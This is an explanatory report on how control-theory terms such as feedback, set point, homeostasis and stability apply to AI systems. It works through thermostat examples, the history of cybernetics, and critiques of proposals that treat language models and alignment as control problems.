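# Control-theory vocabulary in descriptions of AI behaviour: where feedback, homeostasis and self-regulation fit and where they mislead

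## What feedback, set point and homeostasis mean, and how the words reached AI

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a quantity, such as a car's speed on a hill or a room's temperature in winter, near a chosen value despite outside influences. Its terms include feedback, set point and stability, and homeostasis is a closely related term from physiology. Researchers and commentators now apply all of these words to artificial intelligence (AI), writing of feedback in training, stable and unstable behaviour, and models that regulate themselves. Some of these uses keep the full engineering meaning, but others keep only part of it, and a reader who assumes the rest will expect the AI system to do things it does not do.

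Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, "Goal drift arises as a direct analogue of homeostatic failure." Goal drift is an AI system's gradual departure, over many steps, from the task its user gave it. Homeostasis is an organism's maintenance of internal conditions, such as temperature, within the limits it needs to live. Taken literally, the sentence is true only if the system has a variable that tracks how close it is to its task, limits for that variable, a way to sense it and a way to correct it, and if drift happens because this arrangement breaks down. A system that never had this arrangement can also drift, but it is more like a house without a thermostat, which grows cold on a cold night although no regulation has failed. Wang and colleagues write "analogue", so their claim need not be literally true, but how closely drift must resemble homeostatic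 failure depends on what the terms mean.

It also depends on what kind of system is drifting. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text, and changes the weights to shrink the difference. Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. When people later use the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed. It produces a token, the token joins the text, and the model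 computes the next one from the lengthened text. An agent is such a model run repeatedly with tools, for example a search engine or a program that executes code. The surrounding software carries out the action that the model's output specifies, then adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before its next step. Wang and colleagues treat the context as the state of the system, the model as the regulator and the tool results as the feedback signal. (In AI safety research the phrase "AI control" has a different sense, the containment of a system that may not be cooperating.)

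### A heated room

A room would sit at 5°C without heating, and its occupant sets the thermostat to 20°C, which is the set point, or reference value. The room with its heater is the plant, the engineer's term for what is being controlled. A sensor reads the temperature, and a controller subtracts the reading from the set point to get the error signal. The controller sets the heater's output in proportion to this error. A disturbance is anything that would move the temperature if the controller did nothing, such as a cold night or an open window. Together, these parts form a control system, which keeps a variable near a chosen value by acting against whatever pushes it away. The system depends on feedback, which is the return of a system's output, or of its effects, to its input, so that it changes what the system does next. This is negative feedback because it opposes the deviation from the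 set point.

Suppose that each degree of error calls up enough heat to warm the room by 9 degrees. That factor is the loop gain, the amount by which the loop multiplies a signal in one trip round. If T is the temperature at which the room settles, then

T = 5 + 9 × (20 − T), so T = (5 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 18.5°C.

The room settles 1.5 degrees below the set point because the controller supplies heat only in proportion to the error, and with no error it would supply no heat. That 1.5-degree error keeps the heater supplying enough heat to warm the room by 13.5 degrees.

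If the temperature outside falls by 10 degrees, the room would drop to −5°C without heating. With the loop, it settles at (−5 + 180) / 10 = 17.5°C, a fall of 1 degree. For any loop gain L, unheated temperature d and set point r, the room settles at (d + L × r) / (1 + L). The Stanford lecture notes *Feedback control systems* call the fraction 1 / (1 + L) the sensitivity, and here it is a tenth. With a gain of 99, the room settles at 19.85°C before the outside temperature falls, and cools by only a tenth of a degree afterwards. Calling something self-correcting without giving its gain or sensitivity leaves open whether it removes nine tenths of a disturbance or one hundredth.

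An open-loop system does not sense the results of its actions or respond to them. Without the thermostat, a heater fixed at 13.5 degrees of warmth would also have kept the room at 18.5°C on an ordinary day, and a visitor could not have told the two arrangements apart. On the cold night, however, the open-loop room cools by the full 10 degrees. The rooms also differ if the heater loses a tenth of its power. The open-loop room then cools by 1.35 degrees and the closed-loop room by only about 0.15, because the thermostat calls for more heat as the error grows, whatever the cause.

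The controller can remove the remaining 1.5-degree error if it keeps the heat it is already supplying and, at each reading, adds some multiple k of the present error. Engineers call this accumulation of past error integral action. With k = 0.5, the room goes from 18.5 to 19.25°C, then to 19.625°C, and the error halves at every reading. The heater's output stops changing only when the error is zero and it supplies the full 15 degrees. Boyd's *Integral action* works through a similar case, a heated plate. By its formulas, a constant disturbance that would shift the plate's temperature by one unit shifts it by a quarter of a unit under proportional control with a gain of 3. With integral action added, the shift eventually falls to zero.

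Negative feedback does not guarantee stability, which is easy to forget when the phrase is used to mean "self-correcting". A stable loop, roughly, is one in which a limited disturbance causes only a limited error. In the room, each reading multiplies the error by 1 − k. With k = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5 and the error dies out. With k = 2.5 it is −1.5, and an error of 1.5 degrees becomes −2.25, then about 3.4, then about −5.1. The room goes from 18.5°C to 22.25, down to 16.6 and up to 25.1, and the loop is unstable because each correction, though in the right direction, is too large. Delay has much the same effect, because the controller keeps correcting after the need has passed, so a good thermostat switches the heater off a little before the room reaches its set point. For his plate Boyd compares integral gains of 0, 0.2, 2 and 8 and judges 2 about right. A lower gain takes a long time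 to remove the error, and one that is too high causes oscillation or outright instability.

Positive feedback enlarges a deviation. If a loop returns half of any push in the same direction, a push of 1 brings back 0.5, which brings back 0.25, and the total approaches 2. The loop multiplies a push by 1 / (1 − g), where g is the fraction that returns. This is the closed-loop formula from another set of Stanford notes, *Feedback*, with the sign of the loop gain reversed. At g = 0.9 the push grows tenfold and then levels off. At 1 or above it keeps growing until some part of the loop reaches its physical limit, which is why a microphone too near its loudspeaker howls. Watters, in *The Machinery of Feedback*, takes up a reader's suggestion that "howlround", the sound engineer's name for that howl, fits chatbots that hand users their own ideas back, validated and magnified. In engineering terms,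 the comparison requires a gain of 1 or more, because a chatbot that returned half of each increase in a user's conviction would only double the original increase.

Physical limits matter for negative feedback as well. If the heater can add at most 25 degrees, then on an ordinary day the room can reach temperatures from 5 to 30°C, and no controller can bring it to 0°C. The reachable set is the set of outputs that some input can produce from a given start. A system is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every start. The room is controllable between 5 and 30°C because it warms with the heater on and cools with it off. On a night that would leave the unheated room at −10°C, the room cannot reach 20°C. The heater runs at full power whatever the sensor reads, so the loop is in effect open for as long as that lasts.

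### Equilibrium, homeostasis and self-regulation

A variable's return to its old value after a temporary disturbance is poor evidence that it is regulated. An unheated room in equilibrium at 5°C warms if somebody brings in a hot stove for an hour, then cools back to 5°C once the stove is removed, without a sensor, set point or controller. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. A better test is to change the surroundings permanently and measure how far the variable follows. When the outdoor temperature changes by one degree, the unheated room also changes by one degree, while the room with the thermostat changes by a tenth of a degree.

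Walter Cannon, the American physiologist who coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s and made it widely known with *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932), had this difference in mind. He rejected the word "equilibrium" for the body's steady states because it had come to mean the balance of known forces in fairly simple closed systems. But a living body takes in food and loses heat all day, and several organs have to cooperate to keep the blood much the same. After a meal, blood glucose rises, the pancreas releases insulin, and the body stores the excess in the liver. When glucose runs low, the pancreas releases glucagon, which has the opposite effect. The level stays near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. Cannon used "homeostasis" for a condition that can vary within limits. Wang and colleagues likewise describe a region inside which the essential variables have to remain, with corrective action whenever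 they come near its edge.

In homeostasis, unlike thermostat control, the regulated system is itself harmed when the variable leaves its limits. An organism sickens or dies if its blood glucose goes too high or too low. A room is not harmed by being at 10°C, although its occupant is cold. This report uses "self-regulation" for a system that contains both the standard and the corrective action. By that definition, the heated room is regulated but does not regulate itself, unless the person who sets the thermostat to 20°C counts as part of it. Psychologists use the term for people managing their own conduct, by standards that are partly their own and partly other people's.

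The 2026 preprint *Gubernaut* shows how these distinctions work on an AI case. Gubernaut is a separate piece of code that acts as a controller for a language model, which is its plant. The control terms are literal here because somebody built the controller. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1 called "arousal". In one test, a hostile user attacked the system for four turns, then apologised and asked to work together. Over the conciliatory turns, arousal fell steadily from 0.293 to 0.142 with a GPT model, from 0.329 to 0.187 with an Opus model and from 0.345 to 0.207 with a Gemini model. Panels of judges rated how reactive the replies were on a five-point scale, and the median stayed at 2 or below throughout those turns for all four model families tested (GPT, Opus, Gemini and Grok). The preprint presents this recovery as "the homeostatic signature". But any number that decays once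 its input stops will fall in the same way, whether or not the system is holding anything steady, and the arousal figures describe the controller's own state. The judged replies are better evidence because they concern the plant. Comparing the model with and without the controller during the attack is more direct evidence of regulation than anything that happens after the apology.

Wang and colleagues attribute goal drift to the way an agent's context fills with tool results, partial outputs and error messages as it works, so that the original instructions make up a shrinking share of what the model reads. Their remedies include putting the task description back into the context at intervals and adding monitors that detect when the agent nears the edge of its goal region and trigger new planning. If the violations persist, a slower outer loop would revise the goal itself or consult a human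 overseer. These are the parts of a regulator, but many agents don't have them yet. In those agents there is no regulator to fail, so calling goal drift a "homeostatic failure" works better as a design proposal than as a diagnosis.

The word "feedback" is ambiguous in most writing about AI training. In ordinary speech it means comments on someone's work, so positive feedback is praise and negative feedback is criticism. In engineering, positive and negative don't mean good and bad. A loudspeaker's howl is positive feedback, and a thermostat's correction is negative feedback. A teacher's remarks on an essay are comments even if the pupil never reads them, but they are feedback in the engineer's sense only if they alter the next essay. Likewise, a user's click on a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer is feedback in this sense only if it alters later answers. Watters observes that people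 now speak of feedback when they assess machines, each other and themselves, and argues that using the word means adopting an engineering framework. Perhaps it does, but many speakers adopt the framework's prestige without describing an actual feedback loop.

### From governors to language models

Engineers built feedback devices long before they had the word. In the centrifugal governor of James Watt's steam engine, two balls swung outwards as the engine sped up and, through a linkage, closed the throttle. James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical treatment of such governors in 1868. The word came from electronics. Watters, following the *Oxford English Dictionary*, traces "feed-back" to 1916 and Edwin Colpitts's patent for an oscillator, a circuit that keeps a signal going by returning part of its output to its input. The earliest use on record therefore refers to feedback that sustains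 a signal, which is the opposite of the feedback in a thermostat.

Negative feedback entered electronics with the amplifier that Harold Black devised in 1927 (Montagne 2019, *Black's feedback model*). Telephone companies needed to amplify speech repeatedly on long lines, but their amplifiers drifted and distorted. Black's solution was to give up most of the amplification. If an amplifier multiplies a signal by 1,000, and the circuit subtracts a tenth of the output from the input, the overall multiplication is 1,000 / (1 + 100), or about 9.9. If ageing halves the amplifier's own multiplication to 500, the overall figure falls only to 500 / 51, or about 9.8, a drop of about 1 per cent. Harry Nyquist worked out in 1932 when such a circuit will break into oscillation, and Hendrik Bode's book on the design of feedback amplifiers followed in 1945. Åström writes in *The Feedback Amplifier* that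 feedback can "make good systems from bad components". This promise is much of what attracts people who work with AI to feedback. Wang and colleagues regard language models as bad components in this sense, prone to invented facts and silent failures, from which people have to build reliable systems.

In the 1940s researchers began to combine ideas about control from physiology and engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that purposeful behaviour could be understood through feedback. Five years later Wiener's *Cybernetics* named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The name comes from the Greek for a steersman, as does "governor" by way of Latin, and Wiener chose it partly to honour Maxwell's paper. Between 1946 and 1953 the Macy conferences, small meetings in the United States,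 brought mathematicians and engineers together with anthropologists and psychiatrists. John von Neumann, Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson took part, as did the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, whose work on adaptive machines is still often cited in the AI literature. Cybernetics came to cover societies as well as organisms and machines.

The words came through more than one tradition, though. Umpleby and Dent (1999), in *The Origins and Purposes of Several Traditions in Systems Theory and Cybernetics*, explain that several groups developed their ideas in relative isolation, to solve different problems, and complain that students treat systems theory and cybernetics as one field. Cannon's physiology influenced a group at the University of Michigan that worked on a general theory of living systems. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the engineer Jay Forrester built computer models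 of firms in which delayed information made orders and stocks swing, much as in the over-corrected room. Umpleby and Dent warn that people from different traditions may understand the field quite differently. The warning also applies to readers of AI papers, who may meet Wiener's, Cannon's and Ashby's ideas on a single page.

AI took its name and its own direction from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. Accounts differ on how far it then separated from cybernetics. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as closely intertwined by the 1960s. In the more usual account, AI won the money and prestige, while cybernetics split into specialisms and neural network research lost support. The paper's examples help explain the disagreement because they are robots: the Stanford Cart, which learned to follow a white line and avoid obstacles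 using a television camera, and a robotic arm that Marvin Minsky built in 1968. A robot moving through a room needs feedback from its sensors, but early AI was shaped more by programs that could work without it, such as theorem provers. Robotics kept the vocabulary of control engineering through decades when much of AI had little use for it.

Ideas from control theory returned to AI through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and an algorithm makes those that earn a higher numerical reward more likely. Nosrati and colleagues find the term in 1960s research on adaptive control and pattern recognition. They mention Raytheon's Cybertron, an experimental machine of that time that used a punched-tape memory to analyse sonar signals, electrocardiograms and speech. By the 1980s, reinforcement learning had combined ideas from psychology and optimal control, the part of control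 theory that looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Maximising a total reward is the same mathematical problem as minimising a total cost, with the sign reversed. Neither has to involve a set point. A thermostat holds the temperature at a chosen value, whereas a reinforcement learner tries to get as much reward as it can.

The word "feedback" then entered the name of a standard method for training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nosrati and colleagues say RLHF became standard in 2022, although researchers had worked on it for some years before. They describe it as a control loop, though that description is contested. By their account, research linking control theory and AI has picked up since 2023, with studies of whether language models are controllable in the technical sense and how robust they are. Agents gave writers another reason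 to use the old vocabulary, because an agent's actions have consequences that come back to it. Wang and colleagues argue that cybernetics is the science that builders of agents have been missing, in a paper whose title echoes Wiener's popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

### Hesse's test of an analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), offered a way to examine whether a borrowed word fits its new object, which a shared history does not settle. Her example was the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared properties the positive analogy. Properties of the balls that the molecules lack, such as colour, form the negative analogy, or the disanalogies. (These terms are unrelated to positive and negative feedback.) The neutral analogy consists of the properties that may or may not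 carry over, because nobody yet knows. Hesse thought the neutral analogy made a model worth having, because it yields predictions that experiments can test.

Her test gives a mixed result when applied to the heated room and the drifting agent. In both, the result of an action comes back and can affect the next one. But as Wang and colleagues note, a thermostat receives a number, while an agent receives structured text, such as a compiler's error message or a page of search results. The thermostat finds its error by subtraction. Nobody can subtract an error message from a task description, so the agent or a program beside it has to judge how far the agent has strayed. Wang and colleagues add that language models sometimes repeat an earlier plan as if the tool result had never arrived, a fault they call feedback blindness. The loop then only appears closed, because the result has returned to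 the input without affecting the next action.

The neutral part is larger. An agent's distance from its task may not behave like the room's temperature, where each correction removes a fixed fraction of the error (k = 0.5). An experimenter could test this by diverting an agent by a known amount, restoring the task description at regular intervals, and scoring the agent's distance from the task after each reminder. If the scores shrank by a similar proportion each time, the loop would have something like a gain. If they varied erratically, or depended mostly on the reminder's wording, that would suggest that the agent has a correction mechanism but that the room's arithmetic does not apply to it.

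## The case that AI systems are control systems

Some researchers think control theory applies to AI systems literally, not by analogy. In their view, its equations apply to any system with a state (the numbers that, together with later inputs, determine what it does next), inputs someone can choose, outputs someone can measure, and disturbances. An aircraft has all four, and so does a language model. In Nosrati and colleagues' formulation, the model's state is all the text so far. At each step the user either adds a token, which is the control input, or adds nothing and lets the model generate one. The output is the last few tokens. Unlike an aircraft's state, this one consists of discrete symbols and grows at every step, but control theory has branches for discrete systems.

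People who hold this view disagree about what the state is, though. *DNAlign* (2026), a method for suppressing harmful outputs, takes the state to be the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to each token. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts an agent's memory, learning and tool use into one dynamical model. This freedom is normal in engineering, where one engineer may describe a building by its air temperature and another by the heat in its walls. But it also means that "a language model is a dynamical system" is a weak claim, because almost anything that changes by a rule is one, including the unheated room. The hard part is finding a state simple enough for control theory to analyse.

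Beren (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, uses spaceflight to explain the appeal of this view. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own improved successors.) A rocket can't reach Mars on its launch angle alone, because small errors grow, so thrusters keep correcting its course. If alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, works the same way, developers don't need to get an AI's goals perfect at the start. But correcting a course requires measuring the error, and nobody can measure errors in an AI's goals nearly as well as errors in a spacecraft's course.

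### Perrier's ten layers

The fullest statement of the view is Perrier's (2025) position paper *Out of Control*, which argues that optimal control theory should be central to alignment research and could help to fill two gaps in it. The first is a lack of formalisation. Much alignment work consists of observations about particular models, which makes it hard to generalise the results or compare techniques. The second is a lack of coordination, because researchers seldom study how their methods interact. Badly chosen training data, for instance, could defeat a good filter on the finished model's outputs.

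To remedy the lack of coordination, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware to society. Each layer is supposed to have its own state, measurable signals and means of control. The table gives examples from Perrier's much longer lists.

| Layer | Something to measure | Something to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Chip temperature, power use | Voltage, clock speed |
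| 2. System software | Processor and memory load | Resource limits, isolation of programs |
| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | A cap on that size |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of weights | Removal of unimportant weights |
| 5. Training process | Prediction error during training | Learning rate, choice of data |
| 6. Behavioural output | Accuracy, toxicity scores | Output filters |
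| 7. Interpretability | Effect of altering an internal component | Activation steering (changing internal states as the model runs) |
| 8. Preference and reward | People's ratings of outputs | Reward models, written principles |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rates of cooperation | Incentives, communication rules |
| 10. Societal impact | Employment, public trust | Laws, audits |

A control system needs something to connect its signal to its means of control. At layer 1, software does this by reading a chip's load and adjusting its voltage and speed, much as a thermostat adjusts a heater. At layer 4, developers mostly settle the design before training, so the only loop is the slow one in which they learn from one model how to build the next. At layer 10, as Perrier acknowledges, the controls are mainly human institutions. The paper also sorts controls into preventive, detective, corrective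 and directive, the categories used by auditors and security staff. An auditor would count a locked door as a control, even though it involves no feedback. The meaning of "control" therefore shifts between layers, and the claim that AI systems literally are control systems is much stronger at the bottom of the stack than at the top.

Perrier intends the layers to be more than a classification. Each layer should be a well-modelled plant for the layer above it, with known limits on how its outputs respond to its inputs. Engineers could then prove properties of the combined layers.

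### The toy model

To show how such a proof might go, Perrier joins layer 5, training, to layer 6, behaviour. The state w is the list of the model's weights, and the control input u is the training update:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + training noise

The output y is a safety score, such as a toxicity rating:

y(t) = c · w(t) + measurement noise

Here c, the read-out vector, lists how much each weight contributes to the score, and c · w is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its contribution. The aim is to keep y near a target y*. The controller has to minimise the expected total of the squared distance from the target and penalties, which can be small or large, for big weights and big updates.

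The solution has two parts, an estimator and a controller, which are easiest to follow if one ignores the penalty on large weights and tracks only the score. Suppose the target is 0.10, the current estimate is 0.40 and a new reading comes in at 0.46. An estimator called a Kalman filter sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. If the measurement noise has twelve times the variance of the training noise, the best policy in the long run is to move a quarter of the way, to 0.415. The controller then treats this estimate as exact. If a squared change in the score is penalised twice as heavily as an equal squared error, the best controller removes half of the estimated excess of 0.315, which brings the expected score down to about 0.26. Engineers call this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, after its linear equations, squared penalties and bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. A theorem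 called the separation principle guarantees that an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately and still get the lowest expected penalty.

The guarantee is mathematically valid, but it applies to a real model only to the extent that its assumptions hold for that model. The safest assumption is the equation for the weights, since training does work by subtracting an update from them. But Perrier's controller can choose any update, while a training algorithm has to compute its update from the examples in the current batch.

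The assumption that the read-out is linear is more doubtful. A neural network depends on non-linear steps between its layers, so doubling a change to the weights doesn't necessarily double the change in the score. For very small changes, a linear approximation may be accurate enough.

The most doubtful assumption is that the read-out vector, c, is known. If the score is differentiable, developers can calculate how much each weight affects it, but the result holds only for one set of prompts and for small changes to the current weights. More training or different prompts would change the vector. Knowing c for all prompts and throughout training would require knowing how billions of weights produce safe or unsafe behaviour, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to find out. The toy model also treats the weights as hidden and uses the filter to estimate them, although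 the developer can read every weight from a file.

The filter could not recover the weights from the score in any case. If two weights contribute equally, the score depends only on their sum, and training noise makes their difference drift without limit. With independent noise on every weight, the steady filter that Perrier writes down does not exist for a model with more than one weight. This is harmless if only the score matters, but it means that the filter can help regulate the score and not the model as a whole.

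Benjamin Recht, an engineer who has worked on both machine learning and control, points out in *What We've Learned to Control* (2020) that most classical control methods are designed for errors in the estimated state that are Gaussian or neatly bounded, and that the errors of machine-learning systems are neither. He is writing about learned components that serve as sensors, such as the vision system of a self-driving car. A toxicity score usually comes from a sensor of this kind, a second neural network that may be right a thousand times and then wildly wrong about a sentence in an unfamiliar dialect.

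The remaining assumption is that safety has a single target number. Perrier's example is a toxicity score no higher than some threshold, but the squared cost penalises scores below the target as well as above it. With a target of 0.10, a harmless output at 0.04 receives the same penalty as a more toxic one at 0.16. The control law as printed also omits the target, so it works only for quantities already measured as deviations from the target. An engineer could fix both faults quickly, but choosing a number to stand for safety is much harder. Recht (2026), in *You Play to Win the Game*, argues that the optimisation framework gets stuck when costs are ambiguous or when a problem spans several levels of speed and impact. A stack that runs from chip voltages to public trust includes many such levels.

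### The survey by Nosrati and colleagues

Nosrati and colleagues cover far more research than Perrier, and sort it by three ways of joining control theory to language models. In the first, which they call "LLM for control", a large language model (LLM) helps to design controllers. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for the settings of a controller whose response should rise within a second and overshoot its target by less than 20 per cent. In simulation, its settings gave a rise time under a second and an overshoot of about 20 per cent. This is useful, but a model's ability to design controllers has no bearing on whether it is itself a control system.

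In "control for LLM", the model is the plant (the system being controlled), and people steer it by editing its weights, changing its activations or choosing its prompt. Nosrati and colleagues class prompting as open-loop control because the prompt starts the text but isn't adjusted in response to what follows. Some of the activation methods are closed-loop, meaning that they use feedback.

The literal view is on its firmest ground with "control with LLM", which concerns language models built on state-space equations, such as the Mamba family. At each token such a model updates a hidden state h from the token's numerical form x:

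h(k) = A × h(k−1) + B × x(k)

Control engineers use the same equation for aircraft, so what they know about it applies directly. They know, for instance, that h can grow without limit if A has the wrong properties. One variant of Mamba-2 therefore replaces any zero or positive entry on the diagonal of the underlying matrix with −0.00001, which makes the hidden state fade slowly rather than grow without limit. Nosrati and colleagues expect this sort of analysis to ensure "bounded, reliable outputs". It does ensure boundedness but not reliability, because a model whose hidden numbers stay within limits can still state a falsehood.

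The survey bases its case on four parallels between language models and control systems. Both can be described as dynamical systems, both steer a trajectory towards a desired outcome, both rely on optimisation and feedback, and both prioritise robustness and stability under disturbance. The first parallel is true, but nearly everything can be described as a dynamical system. The second is true of a prompted model if the user supplies the desired outcome, in which case the user is part of the control system. The third conflates the optimisation that produced the model with any feedback that acts on it in use. The fourth describes what engineers want from both kinds of system, which is not evidence that language models are robust. The survey acknowledges this elsewhere. It expresses hope for language models as trustworthy as their "electromechanical counterparts", but says that control with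 enforceable hard limits is still largely unrealised, and ends by asking whether alignment is solely a control problem.

### Promises and doubts

If AI systems are literally control systems, researchers who work on training data, output filters and agents would have a common language for comparing results. Instead of relying only on passed tests, they could give bounds on a system's behaviour that hold under stated conditions. They would also learn what is impossible, since every feedback system faces fundamental limits on its performance, as the abstract of a 2020 conference talk, *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*, points out.

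Treating AI systems as control systems may also give early warning of instability. Perrier suggests comparing a deployed model's outputs with a baseline, using the statistical charts that factories use to monitor production lines. Suppose a filter normally flags 200 outputs in 10,000. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of 14, so a day with more than 242 flags, three standard deviations up, would justify a closer look. This check is useful, but it detects a change that has already begun. An engineer who knows the heated room's equations can predict, before anybody switches the heating on, that a correction factor of 2.5 will make the temperature oscillate. For deployed language models, the warning usually comes even later. Nosrati and colleagues say that present safeguards of this type mostly intervene after an unsafe output has occurred.

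Perrier points to control theory's tools for uncertain systems in reply to the obvious objection that none of this is feasible for a system with billions of parameters, highly non-linear behaviour and abilities that nobody designed. Stochastic control builds chance into the equations and aims for safety with high probability instead of certainty. Robust control looks for a controller that copes with every disturbance up to a given size. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, acts and plans again, so it never has to solve the whole problem. In Perrier's view, even a rough model can give useful bounds.

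The reply is fair, but it conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Stochastic control deals with uncertainty about the next disturbance when we have a description of how disturbances behave, but for a language model we lack that description.

Recht shares Perrier's aim. In 2020 he hoped that early work on robust control might carry over to a "robust ML", and contrasted aerospace failure rates of around one in a billion with an image classifier that was right 88.5 per cent of the time. But he doubts that optimal control will achieve this. His own group studied how to control a linear system with unknown equations, and found that with enough data the best method was to estimate the equations and then treat the estimates as correct. Engineers had flown satellites that way since the 1960s, and Recht says the result brought nobody closer to solving new problems in robotics.

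Recht's later criticism, in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), applies directly to the toy model. He explains that linear control with squared costs tolerates a fair amount of error in the model if the controller has access to the true state. If the state must be estimated from noisy measurements, as in LQG control, the result can become extremely fragile to small mistakes in the model. A paper by the control theorist John Doyle proved by example that such controllers have no guaranteed safety margins. The score-only loop above would still settle if updates moved the score twenty times as far as assumed in the model, though not if they moved it the wrong way. But Doyle's example needs only two interacting variables. Beyond linear systems, Recht adds, planning under measurement uncertainty at best has no known fast general method and at worst cannot be solved by any algorithm. He concludes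 that optimal control gives a "false sense of interpretability and rigor", and that robustness in practice comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

Recht is enthusiastic about one of Perrier's tools, model predictive control. He describes two robots that caught a ball in a cup. One, from DeepMind, used reinforcement learning and two cameras, with a wastepaper basket as the cup, and took three days to train. The other used the standard toy and needed only one camera, model predictive control and basic Newtonian physics. This is good evidence for planning with a model where a good model exists. The equations for the ball's motion have been known for three centuries, but nobody has equations of that quality for how a language model's behaviour responds to a change in its weights or its prompt.

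## The case that control terms describe behaviour, whatever produces it

We can disturb a language model and observe how it responds without having equations for its behaviour. On a functional view of control terms, that is enough to test whether it regulates something. A system regulates a variable if the variable stays near some value while outside influences change, whether the system is made of valves, nerve cells or trained weights, and however it came to exist. The test needs the disturbance because the heater fixed at 13.5 degrees of warmth looked exactly like a thermostat until the cold night.

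### The torpedo and the snake

The view took shape in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), where Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed classifying behaviour without looking inside whatever produced it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would extrapolate an aircraft's track to the point it would reach by the time a shell arrived. The paper's method, which it calls "behavioristic", is to record an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that changes the object), and to study the relation between them. The paper uses "functional" for the study of internal structure, the reverse of the word's meaning here.

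The paper first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, as a running cat does, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct the action while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog does not involve feedback, because it is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from eye to brain to muscle in time to correct it. Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba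 follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also state that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which seems to contradict their example of the snake. They reason that reaching a goal requires some signals from the goal at some time, and the snake did see the frog before it struck. In that loose sense the claim is nearly empty, because anything that aims has used information about its target. Behaviour controlled by the remaining error is a narrower and more useful class. They reserved the word "teleological" for it, though philosophers had applied the word to explanations by ends or final causes. A torpedo turns because of the current angle between its course and its target, so no future event has to cause a present one.

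By this classification, a language model that writes a program in one go, without running it, is like the snake. It reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, but gets no signal about whether the program works. An agent that runs the program, reads the error message and edits the code is more like the torpedo.

The best evidence for the 1943 paper's approach is a failure that machines and people share. A machine that steers towards a moving light may over-correct, as the heated room did, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, show no obvious disorder at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely until the water spills. The paper therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Comparing outward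 behaviour had led to a hypothesis about the internal mechanism that physiologists could test.

The phrase "may be interpreted" remains a weakness. The authors conceded that their definition of purpose was vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but defended the concept as useful. The philosophers Richard Taylor and Hans Jonas later attacked them for this, among other things.

### Ashby's machine and Ashby's law

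Ashby's homeostat, finished in March 1948, showed that regulation does not need a designer who knows the right connections. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of each magnet determined the current its unit sent to the others, so each magnet affected all the rest. With some connections the magnets settled in the middle, and with others they moved to the ends of their range. When a magnet strayed too far, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, and it moved again if the magnet still strayed. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and the machine kept changing settings until one combination held all the magnets near the centre. If someone reversed a connection, so that a correction became a push in the wrong direction, the search began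 again.

The homeostat had an ordinary feedback loop and a slower one that rewired it, a combination Ashby called ultrastability. Nobody chose the wiring it settled on, just as nobody chooses the individual weights of a neural network. Anyone who accepts that the homeostat regulated its magnets therefore cannot deny that a trained network regulates something merely because no engineer designed it to. To show that it does, someone still has to disturb the network and find a variable that holds steady. The comparison is also imperfect, because Ashby chose the limits within which the homeostat kept its magnets.

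In a 1956 textbook, Ashby set out a limit on every regulator, the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose the heated room faces four kinds of night and its heater has four settings. Each evening somebody picks a setting, knowing what the night will be like. The table gives the resulting temperatures in °C.

| Temperature without heating | Heater off | 5 degrees of heat | 10 degrees of heat | 15 degrees of heat |
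|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

With all four settings, the room can be at 20°C every night. If the heater can only be off or supply 10 degrees, the room will have at least two different temperatures over the four kinds of night, for example 20, 15, 20 and 15. With a single setting, it will have four. No column contains the same temperature twice, so a setting used on two kinds of night produces two temperatures. The number of outcomes therefore cannot be lower than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which is 4/4, 4/2 and 4/1 in these three cases.

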